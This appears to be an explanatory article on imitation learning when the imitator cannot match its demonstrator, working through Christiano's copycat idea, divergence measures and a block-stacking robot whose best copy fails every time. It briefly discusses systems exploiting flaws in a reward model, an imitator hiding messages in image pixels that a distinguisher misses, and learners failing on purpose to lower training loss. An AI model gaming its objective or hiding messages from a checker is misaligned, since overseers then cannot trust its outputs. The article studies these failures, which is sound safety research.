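# Why imitating humans fails when the imitator cannot match them

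## What does it mean to train a machine to imitate a person?

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system, the imitator, learns how to act from examples supplied by a person or another system, the demonstrator. For example, to build a self-driving car, an engineer can record many hours of human driving and train a program to steer as the human did in each situation. The program is trained on an imitation objective, which rewards it for resembling the demonstrator, whether or not the car reaches its destination. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries different actions and adjusts its behavior based on a numerical reward for doing well.

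This kind of imitation is common in machine learning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems imitate the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems imitate human translators, and voice transcription systems imitate human transcribers. A large language model also starts out by imitating people, since it is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing.

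Most real imitators fall short of their demonstrator in some way, and the training objective determines which shortfalls matter.

### The copycat

Christiano discussed imitation as a way of making AI safe in *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital. The Arbital copy is undated, but the post is probably from around the same time as *How common is imitation?*, which appeared on 4 February 2016. Christiano received a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to his introduction on the podcast AXRP (2021).

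The post examines a "copycat", a system that works out how its user would act in a given situation and acts the same way. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears but ultimately seriously flawed. Its appeal is that the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not attempt an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do the same in its place. This argument is easy to follow and doesn't require anyone to define a good outcome. The idea still has defenders, including Cohen and Hutter (2025) in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

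A second attraction of imitation is that it may give a system less incentive to cheat. When developers train a system on a reward computed by another model, the system can gain by exploiting that model's flaws. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the site of the research group FAR AI, rates this incentive as high for systems that learn from a modelled reward and low for imitators. The ratings are subjective judgements.

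Christiano considers three early objections and thinks none of them is very serious. The first is that it is unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", since a person has hands and eyes and the AI has motors and sensors. He answers that the user can operate the machine by remote control, pursuing their own interests as usual, with all their actions sent in the format of the machine's own outputs. The user may still see things that the machine does not. The imitator then predicts the user's actions from its own sensor readings alone, and its prediction is uncertain where those actions depend on anything else the user knows.

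The human may also be bad at the task. When Christiano wrote, robotic control systems already made movements that a person steering the robot by hand would find very difficult, and he expected the gap to widen. In such cases, he suggests having the human work with the help of one AI, such as one that performs basic motions, and training a second AI to imitate the pair.

The remaining objection is that predicting how a person will solve a problem is a roundabout way to solve it. Christiano replies that the predictor can use any technique that helps. If the person is going to make a plan, a planning algorithm may be a good way to predict it.

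### Policies and the distance between them

People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, so "what the user would do" is seldom a single act. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action the agent might take. For example, a driver might reach the same fork every evening and turn left half the time and right half the time, for reasons the car's sensors do not pick up. The driver's policy at the fork is then 0.5 for left, 0.5 for right and 0 for a U-turn.

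An exact copy has the same three numbers. It can be exact and still often turn left on an evening when the driver would have turned right, because it only has to reproduce how often the driver does each thing. Christiano's phrase holds in a precise sense for an exact copy, because whatever has probability zero for the driver has probability zero for the imitator. The imitator therefore never makes a U-turn. For an inexact copy, the phrase has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure inexactness.

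The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p(x) for the probability that one policy gives to a behaviour x and q(x) for the probability that the other gives it. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all behaviours x. Each term compares the two probabilities for one behaviour and weights the comparison by how often the first policy produces it. The total is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. It also has a plain reading: if somebody watches behaviour that really comes from p, the total is the average amount of evidence per observation that it came from p and not from q.

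The weights come from whichever policy is written first, so the order matters. Forward KL is KL(human‖imitator), and reverse KL is KL(imitator‖human). The KL values below, for three imitators of the driver at the fork, use natural logarithms.

| Imitator | Left | Right | U-turn | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always turns left | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Always turns left | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
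| Copies both turns, rarely makes a U-turn | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |

Forward KL heavily penalizes an imitator that neglects something the human does. The driver turns right half the time, so right turns carry half the weight in the sum, even if the imitator neglects them. Reverse KL penalizes this neglect only slightly, because an imitator that never turns right contributes no right turns to the sum. Reverse KL heavily penalizes the third imitator, which one time in a hundred does something the driver never does. Forward KL gives that imitator an almost perfect score.

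The value is infinite when the sum includes a division by zero. In the second row, this means that a single right turn by the driver proves that the always-left imitator did not produce the record. Infinite values are a poor guide for training because they don't distinguish bad imitators from worse ones. An imitator that always turns left and one that always makes a U-turn both have infinite forward KL, though the first gets half the driver's behaviour right and the second gets none of it.

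When engineers train a network to choose among a fixed list of actions, the penalty can be very large but is seldom infinite, because the output layer normally gives every option a nonzero probability. But if the machine has no way to bring about an outcome, that outcome has probability zero whatever the network outputs.

### Three ways to train an imitator

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to imitate a person by predicting what the person would do. Engineers record situations and the action the human took in each, then adjust the imitator's parameters to make those actions more probable in those situations. Averaged over many recordings, the loss that training reduces is −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p is the human's policy and q is the imitator's. This equals the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the human is, plus the forward KL. Training doesn't change the entropy of p, so reducing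 the loss reduces the forward KL. Engineers don't need to know p to do this, because recorded examples of the human's actions are enough.

Next-token prediction in language models applies the same procedure to text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* classifies supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on sample answers, as imitation learning, along with behaviour cloning. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, imagines a more ambitious use of the method, in which a group of people in a house with a computer respond at the keyboard to images, videos and files. A learning algorithm models the group's policy from a record of their responses, the developers freeze the resulting model, and many fast copies of it work on preventing anyone from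 building a dangerous AI.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes that it is hard to tell from a prediction score whether an imitator is bad in absolute terms. The score depends partly on the entropy of the person's answers, so a middling score may come from a perfect copy of an erratic person or a poor copy of a predictable one. The page also notes that the method needs an imitator that can assign a probability to a given answer as well as produce answers, and a system that produces answers efficiently is not guaranteed to be able to assign probabilities to them.

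Another approach, which looks like the most literal reading of "do what the user would do", is to maximise the match probability, Σ p(x) q(x). This is the chance that the human and the imitator, acting independently in the same situation, do the same thing. In practice, the imitator gets one point when its action matches the human's and zero otherwise. This objective favours whatever the human does most often, so an inexact copy can score best even when an exact one is available. If the driver turns left 60% of the time, an exact copy matches the driver with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while an imitator that always turns left matches with probability 0.60.

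Adversarial imitation adds a distinguisher, usually a second model but sometimes a human, that guesses whether a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator or the imitator. The two models train in alternation. The distinguisher learns to guess more accurately, and the imitator earns a reward for behaviour that fools it. When no distinguisher can do better than chance, the copy is exact. If the imitator always turns left at the 50/50 fork, the best distinguisher attributes every right turn to the driver and every left turn to the imitator, and is correct 75% of the time. Under the usual scoring rule, fooling a perfect distinguisher is equivalent to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that is always finite.

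A distinguisher can detect failures that a prediction score does not reveal. In an example from Arbital, humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator cannot, so the distinguisher only has to check the grid. But it can miss differences it has no way to check. If humans submit photos of cat drawings and the imitator submits similar photos with messages hidden in the pixels, the distinguisher may pass them all. Likelihood training does not have this problem, because it scores the probability the imitator gives to what the human did, not the imitator's own output.

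### Why an imitator may be unable to match

In behaviour cloning, and in adversarial imitation with a perfect distinguisher, an exact copy of the demonstrator scores best whenever the imitator can produce one. Statisticians call it misspecification when no policy available to the imitator equals the demonstrator's.

*Against mimicry* mostly takes for granted that the imitator cannot match the human. Christiano writes that machines and humans have very different capabilities, and that most realistic systems will be unable to mimic a human exactly in any rich domain. His example is a robot that cannot stack blocks the way its teacher does. In the comments under issue 62 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's *Are adversarial examples caused by real but imperceptible features?* (2019), readers asked why it cannot.

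One commenter wondered whether the robot had a physical limitation. If so, having a human demonstrate the task by remote control would seem to solve the problem, because the human could demonstrate only what the robot's arm can do. If the model instead lacked the capacity to represent the human's policy, the commenter would be somewhat surprised if that mattered much. The reply was that a robot can fail to learn a policy its body permits for many reasons. The network may be too small, or there may be too little data. Training may get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Or the robot may have learned from its own play and never encountered anything like the human's way of doing the task. The same commenter granted that some of these reasons fit the example badly.

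More recordings help when the imitator has too little data, and a larger network helps when it has too little capacity, but neither helps when it is missing information that the person has. If the driver at the fork decides which way to turn based on a phone call that the car cannot hear, then 50/50 is the best possible prediction from the car's sensors, however long the training. The car can match how often the driver turns left and still turn the wrong way on half the evenings.

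The discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* includes a more relaxed view of shortages. An imitator with too few samples, or a bad approximation to ideal prediction, could fail, but it would still learn whatever human behaviour it could. A critic in the thread was less sure that an imitator with limited capacity would learn the right parts. It has to model a person's quirks, slips and stray associations along with their values and reasoning, and nothing in the objective marks the values and reasoning as more important. The reply was that a predictor needs to model people only in the situations they will actually be in. That narrows the job, but the predictor must still model the quirks that show up in those situations.

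Language models provide newer examples. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei treats a model's strengths as different from a human's. He says that fine-tuning on human-written solutions helps a model get started on maths problems, but that after that it does better learning from its own attempts. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that imitation fails to reproduce people's ability to go on learning because the model can consider only a limited set of hypotheses. It says that inference can do no better than that set allows, and that the truth lies far outside it, however much text the model can take in at once.

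Christiano told readers that he had written the post mostly with the imitation of an amplified agent in mind. Amplification is his name for a human working with AI helpers, and *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* sets out the steps. The process starts with a human H and a simple agent A[0]. The human gets many copies of A[0] as assistants, and together they form a team called Amplify(H, A[0]). A new agent, A[1], is then trained to be a faster, automated version of the team. This step is called distillation, and imitation is one way to do it. The human then gets copies of A[1], the new team is distilled, and the process repeats.

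Christiano proposed letting an AI help human demonstrators who are too weak on their own. The demonstrator then gets stronger with every round, and a commenter in the newsletter thread concluded that an imitator of limited size must eventually run out of capacity. Christiano's remedy therefore leads to demonstrators that the imitator cannot match.

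## Why would the best copy of a good block-stacker fail every time?

In an example on Arbital, Christiano describes a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block goes on. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. When it fails, its collapses look almost exactly like the person's.

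Christiano writes that for many natural definitions of "best", the best way for this robot to mimic the person is to always fail. He says that always failing maximises the probability that the two do the same thing, minimises the KL divergence between their behaviours, and makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. He doesn't show the arithmetic, which supports the first claim but shows that the other two need a qualification.

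We can model each trial as a quick stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person stacks quickly with probability 0.95, never stacks slowly, and collapses the pile with probability 0.05. The robot never stacks quickly, so it collapses the pile with some probability a and stacks slowly with probability 1 − a. For simplicity, we assume the robot's collapses look exactly like the person's, so only a is left to choose. At a = 0 the robot always stacks the blocks, which is presumably what the person hoped for. At a = 0.05 it fails as often as the person does, and at a = 1 it always fails.

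### Match probability and the two KL divergences

The person and the robot do the same thing only when both drop the pile, which happens with probability 0.05 × a, where a is the probability that the robot drops it. The best choice is therefore a = 1, which gives a match probability of only 0.05. A robot that always stacks the blocks has a match probability of zero.

Reverse KL, or KL(imitator‖human), is

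a ln(a / 0.05) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) / 0)

The person never stacks slowly, so if the robot ever does, the second term divides by zero. The divergence is then infinite under the usual convention, which *An iterated I-projection procedure for solving the generalized minimum information checkerboard copula* (2025) sets out formally. Even a robot that drops the pile 999,999 times in a million and stacks it slowly once has an infinite reverse KL. The divergence is finite only at a = 1, where the second term disappears and leaves ln 20, or about 3.0.

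The person often makes quick stacks and the robot never does, so forward KL contains the term 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0), which is infinite for every value of a. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, note that this happens whenever the expert sometimes does something that the learner never does. So Christiano's claim about KL holds outright only for reverse KL. Ordinary likelihood training minimises forward KL, under which all the robots are equally bad.

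A real robot's movements are a little random, though, so a slow one might occasionally manage a quick stack by luck. Suppose this happens in 1 trial in 1,000 whatever the robot is trying to do, and the robot divides its remaining trials between collapses and slow stacks as before. Forward KL is now finite, and the only part that depends on a is −0.05 ln a, which falls to zero as a rises to 1. Always failing is therefore the best copy again. Its forward KL is 6.36 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms), compared with 6.51 for a robot that fails 5% of the time. The gap is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 nats, and doesn't depend on the chance of a lucky stack, although the totals do.

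The gap of 0.15 is per demonstration, so it adds up even though it is small next to a total above 6. In 100 demonstrations the person drops the pile about five times. A robot that always fails gives each of those collapses 20 times as much probability as a robot that fails 5% of the time. Five collapses are therefore 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as likely under the robot that always fails. The 95 successes don't change this ratio, because both robots give a quick stack the same small probability. The robot that never fails has an infinite forward KL even with the lucky chance, because it gives the collapses zero probability.

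### Telling the robot from the person

Whether always failing makes the robot hardest to spot depends on how the distinguisher's guesses earn their score.

Suppose first that the distinguisher receives a single trial, equally likely to come from the person or the robot, and classifies it as one or the other. If the robot always fails, a quick stack must be the person's and a collapse is probably the robot's. The distinguisher is wrong only when the person's stack collapses. That happens in 5% of the person's trials, or 2.5% of all trials, so the distinguisher is right 97.5% of the time.

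Now suppose the robot fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. The distinguisher can identify the person by a quick stack and the robot by a slow one. A collapse is equally likely to come from either, so the distinguisher can only guess. Collapses make up 5% of all trials and it gets half of them wrong, so it is again right 97.5% of the time.

The distinguisher's best accuracy is the same for every a from 0.05 to 1. Below 0.05 it rises to 1 − a/2, so the distinguisher always identifies a robot that never fails. With more trials, accuracy is still the same for every a from 0.05 to 1. For two trials from the same source, the distinguisher can be wrong only if both end in collapse, and its best accuracy is 99.875% throughout that range.

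So on this test, a robot that always fails is only one of the copies tied for best. Another is a robot that stacks the blocks 95% of the time and drops them the other 5%, on purpose if necessary.

The best possible accuracy in this test is one half plus half the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This distance is 0.95 for all the tied robots. They tie because the best distinguisher for this distance, which Ke and colleagues work out, indicates only which source is more likely, not by how much. When the robot fails half the time, a collapse is ten times as likely to be the robot's as the person's, while a slow stack is certainly the robot's. The distinguisher gives the same output for both, so the robot gains nothing by swapping one for the other.

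Adversarial imitation normally uses a distinguisher that states a probability. Its score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true source, which penalizes doubt as well as mistakes. The average log loss of the best possible distinguisher is ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the robot with the lowest divergence is the hardest to spot. The divergence falls from 0.658 at a failure rate of a = 0.05 to 0.593 at a = 1. Its slope is ½ ln(a / (a + 0.05)), which is negative for every a, so each rise in the failure rate improves the copy, and Christiano's claim is strictly true under this score.

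The robot fails every time because this gives the distinguisher a higher average loss than failing 5% of the time. If the robot fails 5% of the time, the distinguisher gives even odds that a collapse is the robot's, but only 5% of trials are collapses, so its average loss is 0.035. If the robot always fails, the distinguisher gives about a 95% probability that each collapse is the robot's, but 52.5% of trials are collapses, which raises its average loss to 0.100.

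The scores of four of these robots are as follows. The forward KL column includes the 1-in-1,000 chance of a lucky quick stack.

| Robot's failure rate a | Match probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Best accuracy of a one-trial distinguisher | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | infinite | 6.51 | 97.5% | 0.658 |
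| 0.5 | 0.025 | infinite | 6.40 | 97.5% | 0.609 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 6.36 | 97.5% | 0.593 |

These measures correspond to methods that people use. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) write the main imitation methods in a common form and show which divergence each one minimises. Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimises reverse KL, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Ke and colleagues reach the same result for behaviour cloning and GAIL.

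With a perfect distinguisher, the adversarial methods give a higher reward for a collapse than for a slow stack, which pushes the robot towards failure. In GAIL, the reward for a trial is the logarithm of the probability that the distinguisher assigns to the trial having come from the expert. For a slow stack that probability is zero, so the reward is minus infinity. For a collapse the reward is never worse than about −3, even if the robot always fails. AIRL uses a slightly different formula with the same result.

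GAIL's objective also includes a bonus for randomness, so the best-scoring robot in the example doesn't fail every time. It fails about 93% of the time if the bonus has a weight of 0.01, and about 60% of the time if the weight is 0.1. But the bonus doesn't depend on success. It would reward any other alternative to collapsing the pile just as much, such as throwing the blocks on the floor.

### Conditioning on the overlap

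All of these results depend on the overlap between what the demonstrator sometimes does and what the imitator can do. This is close to what Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* calls the "intersection" of a human's abilities and a machine's. In the block example, the overlap contains only the collapse.

Suppose the imitator can choose any distribution over the behaviours within its reach. Write p for the human's distribution, q for the imitator's, and Z for the total probability that the human gives to the overlap. Under reverse KL the imitator must stay inside the overlap, since anything else makes the divergence infinite. Now divide the human's probabilities for the behaviours in the overlap by Z, so that they add up to one, and call the result p*. This is the human's distribution conditioned on the overlap, or how the person behaves on those occasions when they do something the imitator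 could also do. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p*) + ln(1/Z)

The last term, ln(1/Z), is fixed. The other term is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise, so the best imitator copies p* exactly and has a divergence of ln(1/Z). In the block example, Z is 0.05, so the divergence is ln 20, as before.

The result also has uses outside robotics. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves it for generative models whose outputs must satisfy a hard constraint. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) proves it for a database that stores only some of the possible readings of a scanned text, and uses it to justify keeping the probabilities of those readings in their original proportions. The result is helpful in both settings, because dropping what is unavailable and keeping the rest in proportion does the least damage.

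The rule extends beyond reverse KL. An f-divergence is any measure of the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)), where f is convex (its graph never bends downwards). Forward KL, reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are all f-divergences. Ke and colleagues prove that the terms for any group of behaviours add up to at least the single term you would get by treating the group as one behaviour. The sum equals that single term when q is proportional to p across the group.

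We apply the lemma to the set of behaviours the imitator can produce. This set has total probability Z under the human's distribution and 1 under the imitator's, so its terms add up to at least f(Z). The conditioned distribution p* reaches that minimum because it is proportional to p on this set and gives no probability to behaviours the human never shows. The remaining terms come from behaviours the imitator can't produce, and they are the same for every q.

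Under forward KL, the terms for the unreachable behaviours are infinite, so it could not rank any distribution above another. Giving the imitator a fixed small chance of producing those behaviours makes the terms finite, and p* is then the best choice for the rest of its probability. For total variation, f consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. Distributions that stay on the same line score the same, which produces the tie at 97.5%.

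Match probability is not an f-divergence. It favours the human's most common behaviour, as in the example of the driver at the fork. For a limited imitator, it favours the human's most common behaviour within the overlap.

The two rules give different answers when the robot can do more than one of the things the person does. Suppose the person collapses the pile in 4% of trials and knocks the blocks off the table in 1%, and the robot can do both. Under either KL divergence, the best copy collapses the pile 80% of the time and knocks the blocks off the table 20% of the time. Under match probability, the best copy collapses the pile every time, so neither copy ever stacks the blocks.

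One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* reassured readers that a limited imitator would still learn whatever human behaviour it could. More precisely, it would learn the human's behaviour conditioned on the overlap between what the human does and what the imitator can do. Here the only behaviour in that overlap is dropping the pile, so the robot drops it every time.

Conditioning is often harmless, and sometimes it is what a designer wants. In one of Ke and colleagues' illustrations, demonstrators steer round a tree, half the time to the left and half to the right. A car that can only turn left will always go left, which is fine. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for such cases. They ask how an imitator that cannot reach zero divergence should "fail elegantly and safely", and they answer that it should settle on one of the demonstrator's ways of doing the task. They consider this safe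 because the demonstrator has already done something similar. But they also assume that any one of the demonstrator's ways is good enough, and the only one the block-stacking robot can carry out is the bad one.

Ghasemipour and colleagues make a related assumption when they discuss why reverse KL might work better than forward KL. They suggest that people care about the quality of a trajectory, measured by how likely the expert would be to produce it. By that measure, a collapsed pile (probability 0.05) is a better trajectory than a slow stack (probability zero).

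The rule also assumes that the imitator can choose any distribution over the behaviours it can produce, which often isn't true. In another of Ke and colleagues' examples, an expert racing driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the learner's steering follows a bell curve of fixed width. The learner can shift the curve but can't give it two peaks. Behaviour cloning centres the curve between the expert's two routes, so the learner drives into the obstacle.

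Ke and colleagues also tested a choice among fixed policies. The expert picks action a or action b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner can choose one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture of all three actions. Exact calculations showed that minimizing reverse KL selects one of the pure policies, whereas minimizing forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence selects the mixture, which sometimes picks c. If the learner could choose any distribution, minimizing any of the three measures would reproduce the expert's. The choice of measure can therefore matter a great deal when the imitator has only a fixed set of policies, and in these examples reverse KL works best.

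### Changing the example

Even with an almost perfect teacher, the best copy would drop the pile every time. If the person fails once in a million trials, the match probability is a divided by a million, which is still largest at a = 1. Reverse KL is still infinite for every robot except the one that always fails, and that robot's score worsens from 3.0 to 13.8.

The push toward always failing does get much weaker. Under forward KL with the lucky chance, the gain from always failing rather than failing 5% of the time shrinks from 0.15 nats per demonstration to three millionths of a nat. It would take over 300,000 demonstrations to accumulate one nat of evidence for the robot that always fails, and almost anything else in training could outweigh so small a gain. If the person records only 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that they include any failure is about one in a thousand.

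Suppose the person deletes the failures from the recordings. The demonstrator now always stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, and the overlap is empty. Every robot has a match probability of zero, an infinite reverse KL and the largest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a distinguisher spots it every time. Forward KL is infinite, or with the lucky chance it is finite and identical for all robots. Deleting the failures removes the reason to fail but gives the robot no reason to stack slowly. Something else must determine what it does, such as its starting parameters or GAIL's bonus for randomness. If the robot can only collapse the stack or stack slowly, that bonus makes it do each half the time.

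Suppose the person sometimes stacks slowly, so that 1% of trials are successful 10-second stacks, 94% are quick stacks and 5% are collapses. Slow stacking is now in the overlap, and the conditioned distribution gives it a probability of one sixth. The best copy under KL therefore fails five times out of six, and the best copy under match probability still fails every time. For the KL copy to succeed 95% of the time, the person's slow stacks must outnumber the collapses by 19 to 1. If 5% of the person's trials are still collapses, the other 95% must all be slow stacks.

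So far the robot has had two options, stacking slowly and reliably or failing on purpose. A more lifelike robot might also be able to copy the person's quick movements. Suppose that this works 10% of the time and that the pile collapses otherwise. The robot then matches the person when both succeed quickly, with probability 0.95 × 0.10, or when both fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.90. The total is 0.14, compared with 0.05 for failing on purpose and zero for stacking slowly.

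The robot that always hurries also scores better on all four of these measures than any mixture of slow stacks and deliberate failures. Its forward KL is 1.99, its reverse KL is 2.38, its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.430, and the best one-trial distinguisher is right 92.5% of the time. The copy fails nine times out of ten as a side effect of moving as much like the person as it can, although the robot could stack the blocks every time by slowing down.

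Deleting the failures doesn't help this robot either. Against a demonstrator who always succeeds in 3 seconds, the hurried attempt has a match probability of 0.10 and the slow stack has zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.526 for hurrying and 0.693 for stacking slowly. Forward KL is ln 10, about 2.3, for hurrying and infinite for stacking slowly. Only reverse KL is the same for both, infinite, because the cleaned-up demonstrator never drops the pile or stacks slowly. Cleaning the data made collapsing and stacking slowly tie, but when the robot can also hurry, the cleaned data favour hurrying, even though it usually fails.

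Some of these results look like artefacts of the mathematics because they involve infinite values. Ke and colleagues suggest adding noise to both the expert's behaviour and the learner's, so that neither rules anything out completely and the divergence stays finite. In the block example, we could replace 1 in 100 of the person's trials, and 1 in 100 of the robot's, with one of the three behaviours picked at random. Both KL divergences are then finite, and both are lowest when the robot fails in about 94% of the trials that weren't replaced. It stacks slowly in the other 6% only because the noise has added a few slow stacks to the person's record.

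An imitator can similarly lower its training loss by failing early in a long task. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains to agree. Ke and colleagues use a counterexample from earlier work by Laskey and colleagues, in which the expert stays on a racing track and the learner immediately drifts off it. The learner happens to be able to copy the expert's instructions perfectly off the track, so its training loss there is zero. Ke and colleagues think leaving the track is probably the optimal solution for some types of learner. The block-stacking robot could also lower its loss by knocking the pile over at once, if the expert's only response to a fallen pile is to sit back, which is easy to copy.

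Ke and colleagues say DAgger is weak because it approximately minimises total variation, and point out that reverse KL would penalise leaving the track far more heavily. That is true in the driving example, where the expert never leaves the track. But the person stacking blocks sometimes drops them, and under reverse KL dropping them is the only acceptable behaviour for the robot.

A measure that counted a slow stack as close to a quick one would rank the robots differently, and so would a reward for every finished pile. Both depend on a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement isn't in the record of the person's behaviour, which contains only quick stacks and collapses. Christiano describes the "right" emulation, stacking the blocks successfully and slowly, as "a thing that the human never does". He therefore thinks people shouldn't even want the copycat's guarantee that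 it never does anything they wouldn't do.

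## What do the theorems promise when an exact copy is impossible?

Most theorists of imitation learning have assumed that the imitator can learn the demonstrator's policy. This assumption fails for the block-stacking robot, because none of its policies includes a quick stack. In 2025, two groups of researchers built on a 2024 result for the case where the assumption holds, and worked out which guarantees still hold without it.

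### When an exact copy is available

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved how quickly likelihood training closes in on a demonstrator that the imitator can match. They measure the remaining gap by the Hellinger distance, D_H, which compares the square roots of probabilities:

D_H² = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

Here x is a whole run of behaviour, such as a complete drive or a complete answer, and p and q are the demonstrator's and the imitator's probabilities of producing it. The squared distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no behaviour in common, so the distance is never more than √2. The KL divergences, by contrast, can be infinite.

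Suppose training selects, from N candidate policies that include the demonstrator's own, the one that makes n recorded runs most probable. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_H² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ at 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so the distance is at most about 0.06. The length of a run doesn't appear in the formula. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Earlier analyses had suggested that an imitator's errors could compound over a long run, as when a car drifts off course into situations the recordings never covered.

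A small distance also limits the loss of quality. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest form of the bound. If some measure scores each run from 0 to 1, the imitator's average score is at least the demonstrator's minus D_H. In the example above, the imitator loses at most 0.06. The bound holds for every such measure, so engineers don't need to know which one matters. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues tighten the bound to 4 × D_H², which is about 0.015 here.

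### Missing a good copy that exists

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, divide an imitator's shortfall into three errors. Optimization error arises when training fails to find the best available policy, and finite-sample error when there are too few demonstrations. Misspecification error arises when the demonstrator's policy isn't available to the imitator, and no better algorithm or larger computer removes it. They note that it can persist even when a person demonstrates by remote control on a robot of the same make and model as the imitator, because wear and manufacturing flaws make each machine move a little differently.

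Rohatgi and colleagues describe a failure that fits none of these categories neatly. They ask how the policy that training selects compares with the best one available:

D_H²(selected) ≤ C × D_H²(best available) + sampling error

The sampling error goes to zero as the number of recordings grows. If the approximation factor C is 1, training with enough data does as well as the available policies allow. For likelihood training, C can be arbitrarily large.

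Their construction can be illustrated by a driver who goes straight home on 99 nights in 100. On the other night the road is closed, and the driver turns round, which takes 100 small movements. Two imperfect copies of this driver are available. Copy A drives perfectly on ordinary nights, but at a closure it has only a 37% chance of making each movement correctly. Copy B handles closures perfectly but takes a wrong turn on one ordinary night in five. Copy A goes wrong on about 1% of nights and copy B on about 20%, so A is the better driver.

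Likelihood training selects copy B. The loss for each night is −ln of the probability that the copy gave to what the driver did. On a night with a closure, copy A's loss is about 99 nats, because matching the driver takes 100 unlikely movements in a row. Averaged over all nights, that is 0.99 nats per night, while copy B's wrong turns add only 0.22. The search here is already perfect, and more recordings would only make the choice of B more certain.

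Copy A has the higher loss because turning round takes so many movements. If it took 22 or fewer, A would have the lower loss. At 100 movements, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.02 for A and 0.21 for B, a factor of about 10. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this factor grows without limit as the closures become rarer and A's chance of handling them shrinks to match. If every available policy gives each of the demonstrator's steps at least 1/W of the probability that the demonstrator gives it, the factor is limited, but it still grows with H × ln W, where H is the number of steps.

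The trouble comes from the logarithm, which has no upper limit. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, instead compares the available policies with one another using a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the driving example, copy A loses one point to copy B on a closure and gains about 0.056 on each ordinary night. Copy A leads by about 0.045 per night on average, so the method selects it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator's approximation factor is a constant, whatever the length of the run.

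That guarantee is weak because the constant in the proof is 68, though a more careful proof could probably lower it. With that constant, the bound on quality guarantees nothing unless the best copy's squared distance is below about 0.015, so it doesn't cover even copy A. The method is also impractical, since it has to compare large numbers of models on whole sequences.

Next-token prediction is practical because it adds up a separate loss for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a method fixes the imitator's behaviour at each step using only the demonstrator's policy up to that step and its own earlier choices, its factor grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case. This holds even if the method has exact access to the demonstrator's policy. Their proof applies to models with separate settings for each step, and the best copy in it has a squared distance of only 2^−H from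 the demonstrator. At 20 steps that is about one in a million, so a copy 20 times worse would still be very close. They say that finding an example with a larger mismatch is an open technical question.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues find a similar split between what is possible in principle and what is practical. Their algorithm STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning) assumes that the engineers know how the environment responds to each policy. It looks for the test that best tells each policy apart from the demonstrations, and selects the policy that does best on its own worst test. With enough demonstrations, its shortfall in total reward is at most

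3/(1 − γ) × (smallest L1 distance)

The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, taken here over the probabilities of being in each situation and taking each action. The factor 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the task's length, and errors grow only in proportion to it. But STILE has to compare every pair of policies. A million policies make about half a trillion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

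### No good copy to find

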